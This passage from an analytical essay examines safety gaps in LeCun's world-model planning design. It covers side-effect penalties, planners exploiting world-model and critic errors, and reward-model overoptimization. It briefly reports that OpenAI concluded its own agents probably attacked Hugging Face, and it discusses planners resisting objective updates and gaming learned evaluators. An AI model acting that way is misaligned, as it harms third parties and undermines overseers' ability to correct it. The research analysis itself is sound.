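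A real robot has no list of the omitted attributes to leave unchanged, so researchers have tried to measure its overall effect on the world. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed comparing the world with what it would have been if the AI had never existed, and adding a large penalty for the difference. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues penalized an agent for making situations unreachable. Moving a chair incurs almost no penalty under this measure because someone can move it back. Breaking a vase is penalized, even if the designers never mentioned vases, because it makes every situation with the vase intact unreachable.

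The measure needs a point of comparison, and the obvious choices create bad incentives. If the robot compares the world with how it was in the morning, it has a reason to stop guests from eating the cake. If it compares the world with what would have happened without it, it can have a reason to undo its own rescues. For example, if the robot catches a vase that the cat has knocked off a shelf, smashing the vase afterwards lowers the penalty, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so smashing a vase the robot has already saved no longer lowers the penalty.

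Designers also have to decide how much each lost possibility matters. Breaking eggs for an omelette is as irreversible as breaking a vase, and a robot that treats them alike either won't cook or won't protect the vase. Designers can give the vase a greater weight, but that brings back part of the list. A valuable enough task can also outweigh the penalty, as it can any other weighted term.

In LeCun's architecture, a side-effect penalty would miss damage to anything that the state representation leaves out. It still seems worth having as a backstop, because it would probably make a robot less likely to cause many harms that nobody had listed, provided they were physical and hard to undo. It would do little about harms such as a grandmother's loneliness, which involve no physical damage.

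### Refining guardrails as engineers refined jet engines

LeCun accepts that the first guardrails will be wrong. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said there would be no "silver bullet" and no mathematical proof of safety. He expects that systems will sometimes do unexpected things because a guardrail was wrong, and that engineers will then correct it. He called it "ridiculous" to think that getting a guardrail slightly wrong would kill everyone.

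His analogy is the turbojet, which can carry people halfway round the world on two engines. He said engineers refined the design for decades rather than discovering a general principle of turbojet safety. BANG Showbiz's *'Godfather of AI' plays down fears over technology's treat to humanity* quotes an earlier version of the comparison, in which he asked how anyone in 1930, before turbojets existed, could have explained how to make one safe.

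Yann LeCun repeated the argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026, in reply to calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. The Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him as saying that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He added that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity.

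Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give this reply some mathematical support. In a second version of their model, a person checks the world at regular intervals and can change the robot's objective or switch it off. If the robot might destroy something valuable for almost no gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. But if the robot gives up omitted things only to improve listed ones, the person can always make progress by rewarding whatever matters most at the time. In the household example, the family would reward cleaning and cooking until each activity had ten hours, then stop. Combining regular checks with a robot that leaves everything outside its objective alone leads to the best possible outcome.

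The robot must not change the world too quickly for people to react. If it moves all of the grandmother's hours between two checks, the family will find her with none. LeCun predicts that AI will advance gradually, which would give people time to react. But gradual progress in the field doesn't ensure this, because a single agent can do a great deal between checks, and the sharp drops Pan reported occurred as capability rose smoothly.

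People must also notice the harm and be able to recover from it. Jet engines meet these conditions well. A failed engine is hard to miss, a twin-engined airliner can land on its remaining engine, and engineers can take the wreckage apart. LeCun said engine makers have no separate safety group, but they do have a regulator. In the United States, before an engine can be certified, its maker has to release a fan blade at full speed on a test stand and show that the casing contains the damage.

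The early history of jet travel is less reassuring. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up near Italy and killed 35 people. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers made dozens of changes, many of them to prevent engine fires. Flights resumed in March, and in April another Comet broke up and killed 21. The cause was metal fatigue in the cabin, which investigators reproduced by repeatedly pressurising a fuselage in a tank of water. Correcting mistakes eventually made the jets safe, but only after investigators had found the right mistake, and each crash killed only the people on board.

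Robot makers can arrange similar limits. Axios' *Why robots need fences* (2025) describes companies testing humanoid robots inside cages until the machines are safe around workers, and Tesla planning to keep its driverless cars away from intersections it wasn't confident they could handle. Inside a cage, an unlisted harm usually breaks a robot and leads to a new rule. Testing of this kind best supports LeCun's reply, and household robots could go through much of it before they go on sale.

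The approach is weaker for harms that are slow or hidden. A recommendation system that makes a community a little unhappier each month causes no accident to investigate. Even a dramatic failure can take time to trace. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and the company concluded a week later that its own agents had probably carried it out. Some harms also can't be undone. Alt and colleagues give the example of a laboratory system that accidentally makes and releases a hazardous compound. A faulty software guardrail may also be in every robot of the same model, so thousands of them could make the same mistake before the first report arrives.

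LeCun said that a better turbojet is a safer one and that the same holds for AI. That is partly true of following stated rules, as GPT-5's lower violation rate suggests. But a better planner can find harmful plans that a weaker one missed, whereas a jet engine doesn't search for gaps in its specification. A list of guardrails that worked for last year's robot therefore needs testing again when the planner improves, even if the list hasn't changed.

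LeCun's ban on outside changes to the intrinsic cost would have to exempt the robot's makers so that they can refine the guardrails. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not hinder people from changing its objective. A planner may predict that an update will make its current task harder, so the first list of guardrails must include one against interfering with updates.

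## Plans that exploit errors in the world model

Even if the designers add a correct rule against letting children get hold of knives, the robot applies it to a predicted state. If the world model predicts that the toddler will ignore a knife on the low table, leaving it there adds nothing to the plan's cost, although the real toddler may pick it up within seconds.

In their October 2026 review, *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues distinguish an omitted objective from an underestimated cost. When designers omit an objective, the planner can choose a harmful plan even if every prediction is right. When a cost is underestimated, the designers specified the hazard, but an inaccurate prediction makes it look smaller than it is. Adding a guardrail fixes an omission but not a bad prediction. Engineers can't tell from an accident alone which problem caused it, so they need a record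 of both what the robot predicted and what happened.

### How the search finds the errors

In another version of the warehouse robot example, the guardrail scores each plan from 0 (no violation) to 1 (a full violation) and has a weight of 100. The short aisle would take the robot within a worker's reach, but the world model predicts a violation of only 0.05.

| Plan | Task cost | Predicted violation | Predicted total | Real violation | Real total |
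|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long aisle | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Short aisle | 2 | 0.05 | 7 | 1 | 102 |

The planner compares 7 with 10 and takes the short aisle, which has a real cost of 102. A weight above 160 would have prevented this by raising the aisle's predicted cost above 10. But if the model had predicted no violation, no weight would have been large enough, and even a hard constraint would have allowed the plan. A larger weight also increases the penalty for false alarms. At a weight of 200, a predicted violation of 0.05 adds 10 to the cost of a harmless detour.

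A world model that is badly wrong about the short aisle may be right about nearly every other plan. Suppose it fails to predict the violation in one of every 1,000 harmful plans. As with the frozen kindness score, the chance of at least one such failure rises from 0.1 percent for a single harmful plan to 63 percent (1 − 0.999^1000) for 1,000.

The 63 percent figure is again correct only if errors are independent. Real errors cluster, because similar plans pass through similar states. If all 1,000 plans were small variations on one route, the model would probably fail to predict the harm in nearly all of them or in none, and the risk would stay close to 0.1 percent.

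The planner will choose an overlooked plan only if that plan also scores better than every other plan examined, which usually means that it has a lower task cost than the best safe plan. Harmful plans are often shortcuts, so this may well happen. If one overlooked plan in ten had a low enough task cost, the chance that the planner chooses a harmful plan would be about 9.5 percent.

Practical planners search more cleverly than this calculation assumes, which can make the problem worse. DINO-WM uses the cross-entropy method, which in a typical setting draws 300 plans at random, keeps the ten with the lowest predicted cost, draws the next 300 near those ten, and repeats this for 30 rounds. If the model underestimates the cost of one of the ten, later rounds draw more plans close to it, and many of those will share the error.

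Researchers call this model exploitation. It is a case of what James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006: when someone picks the best of many uncertain estimates, the winner will on average turn out worse than its estimate. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, apply the idea to world-model planners by writing the predicted cost of a plan a as

c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a)

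where ε is the prediction error. They assume that the errors average zero, have a typical size σ and don't depend on the real costs, and that the N candidate plans are fixed in advance. The plan with the lowest predicted cost then has an expected real cost at most 2σ√(2 ln N) above that of the best candidate. With σ at 1, this limit is 4.3 for ten plans and 8.5 for 9,000.

That growth is slow, so the limit stays low for planners whose errors are small and similar in size. An overlooked violation, however, is a rare and very large error. If the model underestimates a 100-point penalty by 95 points in one plan in 1,000, the σ needed to cover such errors is so large that the limit exceeds the penalty. Jia and colleagues also note that the cross-entropy method adapts its candidates as it goes, so they treat their results as predictions to test, not as guarantees.

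*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the chosen plan's real cost is at most 2g above that of the truly best plan, where g is the largest gap between predicted and real cost among the candidates. The proof assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed. The chosen plan's real cost is at most g above its predicted cost, its predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's, and the best plan's predicted cost is at most g above its real cost. In the warehouse, g is 95, so the chosen plan could be at most 190 worse than the best, and it is actually 92 worse.

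Developers usually check a world model by its average error on held-out data, but You and colleagues show that this average puts no limit on g. A model can be perfect on every state in its training data and still be wrong by any amount on the unfamiliar states that candidate plans reach. In their experiments, average one-step error did not explain a 14-point spread in success between models trained from different random starting points. The direction of an error also matters, because overestimating the cost of a good plan can make the robot waste time, while underestimating the cost of a harmful plan can lead the robot to carry it out.

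### Search effort and real performance

Researchers have now measured how planners of the kind LeCun proposes exploit errors in their world models. These planners minimise only the distance to a goal image, so their failures are failed tasks rather than injuries, but a guardrail cost would be computed from the same error-prone predictions.

Jia and colleagues tested a planner on Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In one task, the arm had to open a door. The world model predicted that the planner's chosen movement would open it, but the door stopped halfway. Jia and colleagues carried out the planner's choices in the simulator and scored the results with the planner's own cost. When applied to the actual outcomes, the cost separated successes from failures with an accuracy of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When applied to the model's predictions of the same outcomes,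 its accuracy was 0.54. The cost was nearly right, but errors in the predictions made it little help in telling successes from failures.

The planner then evaluated four times as many plans in each round. The table also covers PushT, a simpler task in which the planner pushes a T-shaped block into position.

| Task | World model | Solved with normal search | Solved with four times the search |
|---|---|---|---|
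| PushT (96 tasks) | DINO-WM | 62 | 70 |
| PushT (96 tasks) | JEPA-WM | 68 | 70 |
| Metaworld (112 tasks) | DINO-WM | 45 | 43 |
| Metaworld (112 tasks) | JEPA-WM | 27 | 34 |

On Metaworld, the larger search found a lower predicted cost in 108 of the 112 tasks, yet DINO-WM solved two fewer. JEPA-WM, a related model, solved seven more, which could be chance. Changing only the model can change the main reason a planner fails. Jia and colleagues stored the PushT models' numbers with fewer digits, as engineers do to fit a model onto a smaller computer. After this change, most of DINO-WM's failures came from plans the model had overrated rather than from good plans the search had missed.

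LeCun's preferred method, following the slope of the predicted cost, seems especially prone to exploiting errors in the world model. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot's real distance from the target fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first ten adjustments of the plan, but was 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling throughout, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. Most of the computation therefore improved the predicted distance but not the real one.

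Liu and colleagues also gave the same model eight plans at a time and checked whether it ranked the best one first. It did so 27 percent of the time with plans taken from recorded behaviour, against 12.5 percent for guessing. With plans that long gradient searches had tuned against the model, it did so 12 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-authored, found the same weakness. In a simple maze, gradient planning lowered the predicted cost without lowering the real one, while the cross-entropy method, which searches by sampling, showed almost no gap between the two. Sampling doesn't always prevent this, though, since Jia's failures on Metaworld came from the cross-entropy method.

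Some planning failures come from the search rather than the model's predictions. Jia and colleagues looked at 20 failures on PushT and found that in 17 of them the model gave a known solution a lower cost than any of the 900 plans they had recorded from the search. The model had ranked the solution correctly, but the search had missed it. *IMWM* (2026) reports that replacing the learned model with the true dynamics barely improved a planner, because its search was the weak part. These are mostly simple tasks, where prediction errors are small. A failed search is also less of a safety problem than an overrated plan. The plan it finds is likely to have a high predicted cost, and designers could tell the robot not to act on such plans. That check would miss an overrated plan, because its predicted cost is too low.

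Researchers had found the problem earlier in model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its surroundings and improves its behaviour inside that model. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which more accurate predictions of the next step did not always come with better control. They also cite a study in which agents with explicit safety constraints still violated them while learning and exploring.

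### How far ahead to plan

Errors usually grow along a plan, because the model's prediction for one step becomes its input for the next. If each step adds 2 cm of error, a 30-step prediction could be off by 60 cm, enough to turn a safe pass into a collision. In 2019 Michael Janner and colleagues proposed addressing this problem in model-based reinforcement learning by starting many short imagined sequences from real recorded states instead of running a few long ones.

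Short planning horizons greatly reduce capability. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested planners that imagine five steps ahead on tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. The models ranked actions reliably only for targets five to ten steps away. Even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, success fell from 92 to 41 percent when the target moved from five to twenty steps ahead, so prediction error was not the cause. For example, a robot that has to move its gripper away from an object before grasping it seems to be making things worse for the first five steps.

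They then tried several ways of reaching distant goals.

- Planning once and carrying out the whole plan succeeded in 23 percent of attempts.
- Replanning from new observations raised this to 30 percent.
- Imagining all the way to the goal raised it to 47 percent.
- Giving the planner nearby subgoals, taken from an expert's demonstration, raised it to 76 percent.

Predicting further ahead therefore helped more than it hurt, and one model still ranked the expert's actions well with 30-step predictions. But Alrasheed and colleagues compared expert actions with random or slightly altered ones, and the maze experiment suggests that a model can do well on that comparison and still fail on plans an optimiser produces.

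A short horizon also weakens guardrails, because the planner can't penalize a violation that lies beyond the last predicted step, as in the example of the short-sighted car. LeCun's trainable critic is supposed to estimate the cost beyond that point, but a planner can exploit errors in the critic's estimates too.

Replanning catches errors that become visible before they cause harm. If the robot predicted that a stack of boxes would stay upright and then sees it wobble, its next plan can account for that. Replanning doesn't help if the harm happens in the first step. Each new search is also another chance to pick an overrated plan. If that chance were 1 percent per search, a robot that replanned 20 times per errand would pick at least one overrated plan in 18 percent of errands, again assuming independence.

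### Retraining on the planner's mistakes

An obvious fix is to retrain the model on what really happens when plans that exploit its errors are carried out. Agrawal and colleagues tried this with a method they called Online World Modeling, which ran the planner, carried out its plans in a simulator, and added the results to the training data. Gradient planning didn't improve on two of the three tasks, and the gap between predicted and real cost remained. They attribute this to the predicted cost staying as rugged as before despite the extra data, with many false low points where a gradient search could get stuck.

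They had more success with adversarial training. For each training example, they computed the small change to the state and the action that would most increase the model's error, and trained the model on the altered version. This smoothed the predicted cost and narrowed the gap. Gradient planning then beat the cross-entropy method on three of the six simulated tasks and matched it or came within a point on the other three, in about a tenth of the computing time. In the maze it succeeded 98 percent of the time, up from 68 percent. Changes that are too large make the model worse, and the team did not test the method on a physical robot.

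This is useful evidence, but the training covers small alterations of situations already in the data. A guardrail also has to work when a plan leads to situations quite different from those.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Designers can instead try to detect when the model has too little data to predict reliably. The usual tool is an ensemble, a set of separately trained models like the predictors in Seo and colleagues' filter. They tend to agree where training data was plentiful and disagree where it was sparse. Suppose three models predict violations of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.9 for the short aisle. A planner that uses the highest prediction gives the plan a total of 92, and one that uses the average gives it about 54, so the robot takes the long aisle either way.

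Models trained on the same recordings have the same gaps, so their mistakes are not independent. If each of the three models overlooked one harmful plan in 1,000 and their mistakes were independent, all three would overlook the same plan only once in a billion. If half of each model's misses were shared by the other two, all three would overlook one harmful plan in 2,000, which is half the rate of a single model. An ensemble also multiplies the computing needed for every plan.

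The disagreement can go into the cost as a penalty:

total = task cost + w × predicted violation + λ × uncertainty

With an uncertainty of 0.4 for the short aisle and λ at 10, the penalty raises that aisle's total from 7 to 11, so the planner chooses the long aisle, whose total is 10. To raise the predicted cost of plans that lead away from the training data, You and colleagues recommend a term of this kind. Tianhe Yu and colleagues' MOPO, from 2020, similarly subtracts a multiple of the estimated model error from the reward for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings.

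An uncertainty penalty is a soft penalty, and a long job can outweigh it. In the 50-parcel shift, a guardrail weight of 500 protected the worker because the model predicted the full violation. If the model predicts a violation of only 0.05, the short aisle totals 129 (100 for the task, 25 for the guardrail and 4 for uncertainty) against 500 for the long aisle, so the robot takes the short one. MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi and colleagues published the same year, is stricter because it treats any sufficiently unfamiliar situation as a failure that ends the episode, much as Seo and colleagues' filter does.

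All of these methods depend on accurate uncertainty estimates. Wang and colleagues report that in the experiments behind COMBO, a later method from Yu's group, the estimates were unreliable enough to harm performance. COMBO avoids using them by giving low values to imagined situations that the recordings don't support. The review adds that an estimate can be accurate on average and still wrong for the plans a planner selects. If a model assigns equal confidence to its predictions for 1,000 plans and 999 are right, that confidence is well founded, but the planner may still select the plan with the wrong prediction. Such an estimate therefore can't replace the error bounds that control engineers use in their proofs.

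The penalty reduces the robot's capability by making it too cautious. A safe new route with a task cost of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.4 would score 12 under the same penalty, so the robot would never try it or collect the data that would show it was safe. The cruder of Seo and colleagues' filters left runs unfinished for this reason. In an emergency, when every option is unfamiliar, the penalty may no longer separate good plans from bad ones.

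### Staying close to recorded behaviour

A planner can also avoid proposing unfamiliar plans, rather than scoring them harshly. Liu and colleagues trained a generator on recorded behaviour to suggest plans for a given goal, and used the world model only to choose among them. Choosing among 100 suggestions left the robot 20.2 from its target on average, closer than gradient search got it with any number of adjustments. In a second version, the planner can adjust the suggestions slightly but is penalised for moving away from them. The generator also helped with planning in levels. The upper level placed 0.3 percent of its subgoals inside walls with the generator, compared with 2.3 percent under gradient search.

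Alrasheed and colleagues tried the same division of labour with a trained robot policy that proposes eight actions at a time. Letting the world model choose among the eight raised the success rate from 65 to 77 percent over 16 tasks. This is probably the safest way to use a world model today, because the policy limits how far the search can go.

Robots sometimes do better when the world model doesn't choose their actions. Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 recorded movements that best matched the robot's current position and goal, and compared two ways of using them on 168 new Metaworld tasks. The robot solved at most 87 tasks when the model picked one movement, and 127 when the robot carried out the average of all 30. But on a task where an agent has to go through a door in a wall, averaging solved 3 of 64, because the recorded paths pass through the door at different times and their average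 runs into the wall. The planner solved 59 when it started its search from the recordings.

The method needs many recordings of people or robots doing nearly the same thing. It also requires a target position for the hand, and without one the average solved only 13 of the 168 tasks. Staying close to demonstrations will suit a warehouse robot that repeats a few hundred movements much better than an assistant that must handle whatever its owner asks.

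Byrnes's objection that such caution would cripple an agent's ability to learn and invent applies to all these methods, especially when the agent does research. An agent designing a better solar cell, for example, has to consider materials that nobody has made, which its data can't cover. He adds that a planner can't distinguish a brilliant idea from an error in its own estimates, since both appear as a plan with a surprisingly low cost. A penalty on unfamiliar plans therefore removes the good ideas along with the errors.

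This objection has a partial answer, because a plan can be new in one respect and familiar in others. A laboratory robot can test an unknown compound with movements it has made thousands of times, in milligram amounts, inside a sealed cabinet. Designers could heavily penalize unfamiliar physical actions without penalizing the choice of compound. Each experiment would then add data, and the agent could gradually extend its range, as Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter intervened less often while its model improved.

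But the guardrail also most needs a correct prediction for this compound. If the robot's model has never seen anything like it, the model can't reliably predict whether it is toxic or explosive, so the precautions have to be small quantities and the cabinet. Byrnes's objection stands for research whose effects can't be kept small, such as releasing an engineered organism. Keeping the agent close to its data would rule out the experiment, and letting it go further would mean the guardrail was scoring an unreliable prediction.

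## The trainable critic

Even with a perfect world model, LeCun's planner would miss harms that occur after its last predicted step, so the agent relies on the trainable critic to estimate them.

Suppose a household robot is carrying laundry upstairs through a gate that keeps a toddler off the stairs. The robot plans ten seconds ahead. Leaving the gate open has a task cost of 10, and stopping to close it has a task cost of 12. If the gate stays open, there is a 2 percent chance that the toddler will fall about half an hour later. The guardrail against injuries has a weight of 5,000, so leaving the gate open has an expected injury cost of 100. But the fall would happen long after the ten seconds the robot plans for, so without a critic the planner compares only the task costs and leaves the gate open.

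A critic adds an estimate of later costs to the last predicted state. In the table, it estimates zero for a closed gate.

| Plan | No critic | Accurate critic (estimates 100 for an open gate) | Inaccurate critic (estimates 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the gate open | 10 | 110 | 11 |
| Close the gate | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The guardrail and its weight are the same in all three columns. The robot closes the gate only in the middle column, because an immutable guardrail can prevent a delayed harm only if the learned critic predicts it.

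Planning half an hour ahead instead would take 1,800 steps. LeCun calls running the world model "onerous" and wants the critic to anticipate long-term outcomes while running it as little as possible. Prediction errors also add up. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) proves a limit on how much worse a plan can be than the best one, and that limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), a survey, favours planning in levels for long tasks, as LeCun does. An upper level that predicted minutes at a time might foresee the fall, but its coarser predictions could easily leave out the gate.

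Designers could instead put a fixed penalty on leaving the gate open, which the planner would count immediately. This works without a critic, but only for hazards somebody has thought to list.

### How the critic learns

In LeCun's 2022 paper, the intrinsic cost module stores triplets of time, state and intrinsic cost, written (τ, s[τ], IC(s[τ])). In training, the critic retrieves a past state and the intrinsic cost recorded some time δ later, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss

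||IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ])||²

The average minimises squared error, so if 2 in 100 recorded states with an open gate had an injury cost of 5,000 at the later time, and the rest had none, the critic would learn to estimate 100. But this loss uses the cost at only one later moment. If δ were one minute, the critic's estimate would not account for a fall half an hour later.

LeCun calls this the simplest scenario and suggests that a critic could also predict the expected total of discounted future costs. Reinforcement learning researchers call such an estimate a value function:

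V(s[0]) = average of Σ γ^t c[t], summed over all later steps t

Here c[t] is the cost at step t, and the discount γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later costs count for less. LeCun compares his method to A2C, a standard algorithm in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. Such critics usually learn one step at a time, by moving V(s[t]) towards c[t] + γV(s[t+1]). Without needing a recording of the whole half hour, the critic first learns that a toddler on the top step is likely to fall, then that a toddler walking towards the stairs is likely to reach the top step, and eventually that an open gate is dangerous.

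Discounting can cancel a guardrail even if the critic is perfect. With γ at 0.99 per second, a cost of 5,000 that arrives in half an hour counts for less than 0.0001, and the robot leaves the gate open. With γ at 0.999, it counts for about 826, or 17 after allowing for the 2 percent chance, enough to make the robot close the gate. Designers usually choose the discount to make learning stable, but here it also determines how far ahead the guardrail can affect the robot's choices.

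Read literally, LeCun's formula also adds the critic's estimate at every predicted state, so a ten-step plan would count the same fall up to ten times. Most planners add the estimate once, at the end.

The memory can also hold states that the agent only imagined while planning. This helps with safety because a planner considers many bad plans before rejecting them, and the critic can learn from accidents that never happened. But the world model generates these states, so if it fails to predict a fall, the critic learns from an imagined trip in which the toddler is fine.

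### Plans unlike anything in the memory

Byrnes describes two generalization problems in LeCun's design. The first is whether a frozen prosociality score stays accurate in unfamiliar situations. The second is that the critic has to estimate the cost of future plans from costs the agent has already recorded, although those plans may be unlike anything in its past. Byrnes argues that once an AI can invent new technology, it can take actions that would change the world more than anything in history, and its search will tend to pick the plans whose cost the critic underestimates.

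The second problem would remain even if the intrinsic cost were perfect. Suppose a research agent considers releasing an engineered microbe that digests plastic waste. Its critic has learned from laboratory spills, which did little damage and took an hour to clean up, so it predicts a low intrinsic cost for the release. The agent chooses the plan based on that prediction. Years later the microbe destroys the insulation on buried cables, and only then can the intrinsic cost register the damage.

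A milder version of this problem has appeared in planners that learn from a fixed set of recordings. *IQL-TD-MPC* (2023) warns that a learned value function may "hallucinate" very good actions that are not in its training data.

The critic has an advantage over a frozen score because it keeps learning. If a plan turns out worse than predicted and the agent survives, the critic can correct its estimate. This is a reasonable way to learn about minor harms such as scratched floors, but not about microbes, which could cause severe harm before the critic corrects its estimate.

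In a footnote, Byrnes suggests a way round both problems, which he links to what alignment researchers call outer alignment (whether the objective matches what the designers want) and inner alignment (whether the trained agent's motives match the objective). If engineers could interpret the trained critic well enough, they could check whether it assigns lower costs to the plans the designers would want, without needing a perfect intrinsic cost. For the stairs, this might be fairly simple, since engineers could change only the gate in the state representation and see whether the critic's estimate rises. For the microbe, they would have to know which features of an unprecedented plan the critic responds to, and why. Byrnes does not claim that interpretability is good enough for this.

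### Optimizing against a learned evaluator

The best measurements of how a learned evaluator fails under search come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which are networks trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small model and scored the results with the large one.

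When they kept the best-rated of n answers, the rise and fall in the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the small model, and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. For large n, d is roughly √(ln n − 1). The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. If quality peaked when the reward model chose among 20 answers, the formula would put it back at its starting level at about 10,000. The team fitted the formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

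Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores held up better under search. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original answers did not measurably improve true quality at a given distance and worked much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that a larger language model did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one, which is mildly encouraging. They attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep favouring length well past the point where it helps.

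Adding labels brings only slow gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 labelled pairs. For each reward model, they searched among up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest true score reached. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. Growth in proportion to the number of labels, or to its square root, fitted much worse. For the smallest reward model, the pattern could not be distinguished from growth with the plain logarithm, which is also very slow.

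Their theory explains why. It treats possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve, so a label reveals nothing about answers that nobody compared. The gain over an average answer is then at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality, M the number of labelled pairs, p the share of answers relevant to a given question, and K the amount of search, measured as d². If every answer is relevant, going from 600 labels to 300,000 raises the limit that labels impose from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. That is 37 percent more quality for 500 times as many labels. The theory also implies that designers should increase the search only in step with the logarithm of the number of labels.

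Real networks do generalize to answers that nobody labelled, so the theory is too pessimistic about answers similar to the labelled ones, though it is probably more realistic about very unusual ones. These experiments also measure average quality, whereas a guardrail has to prevent the worst outcomes. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, in which an agent that optimises for outcomes over a large enough range of possibilities leads to catastrophe with high probability.

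### Critics inside planners

Robot planners already use critics much as LeCun describes. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) introduced TD-MPC, a method that predicts a few steps in a learned representation space and scores each plan by

Σ γ^h r[h] + γ^H V(z[H]), summed over h = 0 to H − 1

Here r is the predicted reward, z[H] is the last predicted state, and V is the critic's estimate of the reward after that state. Overestimating a reward is equivalent to underestimating a cost.

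Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured this mistake in TD-MPC2, a later version. They compared the critic's values with the rewards that simulated robots collected over 100 attempts. The critic overestimated by 15 percent for a one-legged hopper, 231 percent for a trotting dog, 746 percent for a humanoid crossing slopes, and 2,159 percent for a humanoid running. The largest percentages may partly reflect low true scores, since the method did badly on many humanoid tasks, but the error did not shrink with training.

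They trace the error to a mismatch between the planner and a faster learned policy. The planner chooses the actions and so fills the training data, but the critic has to evaluate the policy's actions. The policy drifts towards actions the planner never takes, and nothing corrects the critic's values there. In a toy example, the critic overrates a bad destination. An agent that starts on the left always goes to the best destination and never visits the overrated one, so the error survives. When the agent starts on the right, the critic misleads it. LeCun's simplest training rule has no separate policy, so it would avoid the mismatch, but any critic that learns only from places the planner goes could keep an error of this kind.

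Lin and colleagues reduced the overestimation by penalizing the policy for straying from the planner's recorded actions. This more than doubled the average score on a set of humanoid tasks, and the robots moved more cautiously. Planning gives little protection against a bad critic when the horizon H is short. In their analysis, planning is guaranteed only to multiply the effect of critic errors by γ^(H−1), a reduction of about 2 percent for three steps and a γ of 0.99.

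Another remedy is to make the critic pessimistic. In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) trained several critics and lowered the value of a plan's last state when the critics disagreed about it. Together with two other changes to the training, this raised the average score from 98 to 387 on a hard balancing task and from 199 to 466 on a hurdles task. On a running task, the average score fell from 852 to 658, and results varied greatly between training runs. Boyalakuntla and colleagues say that disagreement is only a proxy for uncertainty and does not measure how wrong the critic is.

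Learned critics are also used with the joint embedding models that LeCun favours. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun, point out that the distance these planners minimise can be misleading. An agent next to a wall may be close to a goal on the other side and still have a long way to walk. They therefore train the encoder so that the distance between two states reflects how many steps it takes to get from one to the other, which turns the distance into a value function. Their best version lets the distance differ by direction because, for example, going downstairs is easier than going up.

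| Simulated task | Best standard joint embedding model | Best value-guided model |
|---|---|---|
| Door in a wall, small steps | 55% | 71% |
| Door in a wall, large steps | 89% | 96% |
| Unfamiliar mazes | 54% | 63% |

These are success rates over 200 walls and 80 mazes, and the critic measures only progress towards a goal, not harm. Destrade and colleagues acknowledge that the learned values are inaccurate, especially for states far from the goal, because training rarely samples distant pairs and the discount weakens the signal from them. This is a problem for guardrails, which would depend on the critic most when harm follows a long delay. They add that their training method is biased in random environments. It learns from the better outcomes in its recordings, so it can mistake luck for a reliable result. A critic for injuries with the same bias could underestimate the danger of an open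 gate because it would learn from the times when nobody fell.

### Harms the critic has never observed

Suppose a robot dries laundry next to a heater, which causes a house fire once in 100,000 times. If a fire has a cost of 10 million, the expected cost each time is 100. After drying laundry this way 10,000 times, the robot has a 90 percent chance of never having caused a fire, in which case its average recorded cost is zero. If it has caused one fire, the average is 1,000, ten times too high. A critic that learns only from recorded costs cannot learn the correct value of 100 from this much experience.

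Engineers can add simulated fires to the memory, but must also get their frequency right. If half of the simulated cases end in a fire, the critic learns an expected cost of 5 million. Engineers could use fire service records to estimate the rate for heaters and correct the average. No such records exist for an engineered microbe, and a simulation can include only accidents that its builders can anticipate or the world model can predict.

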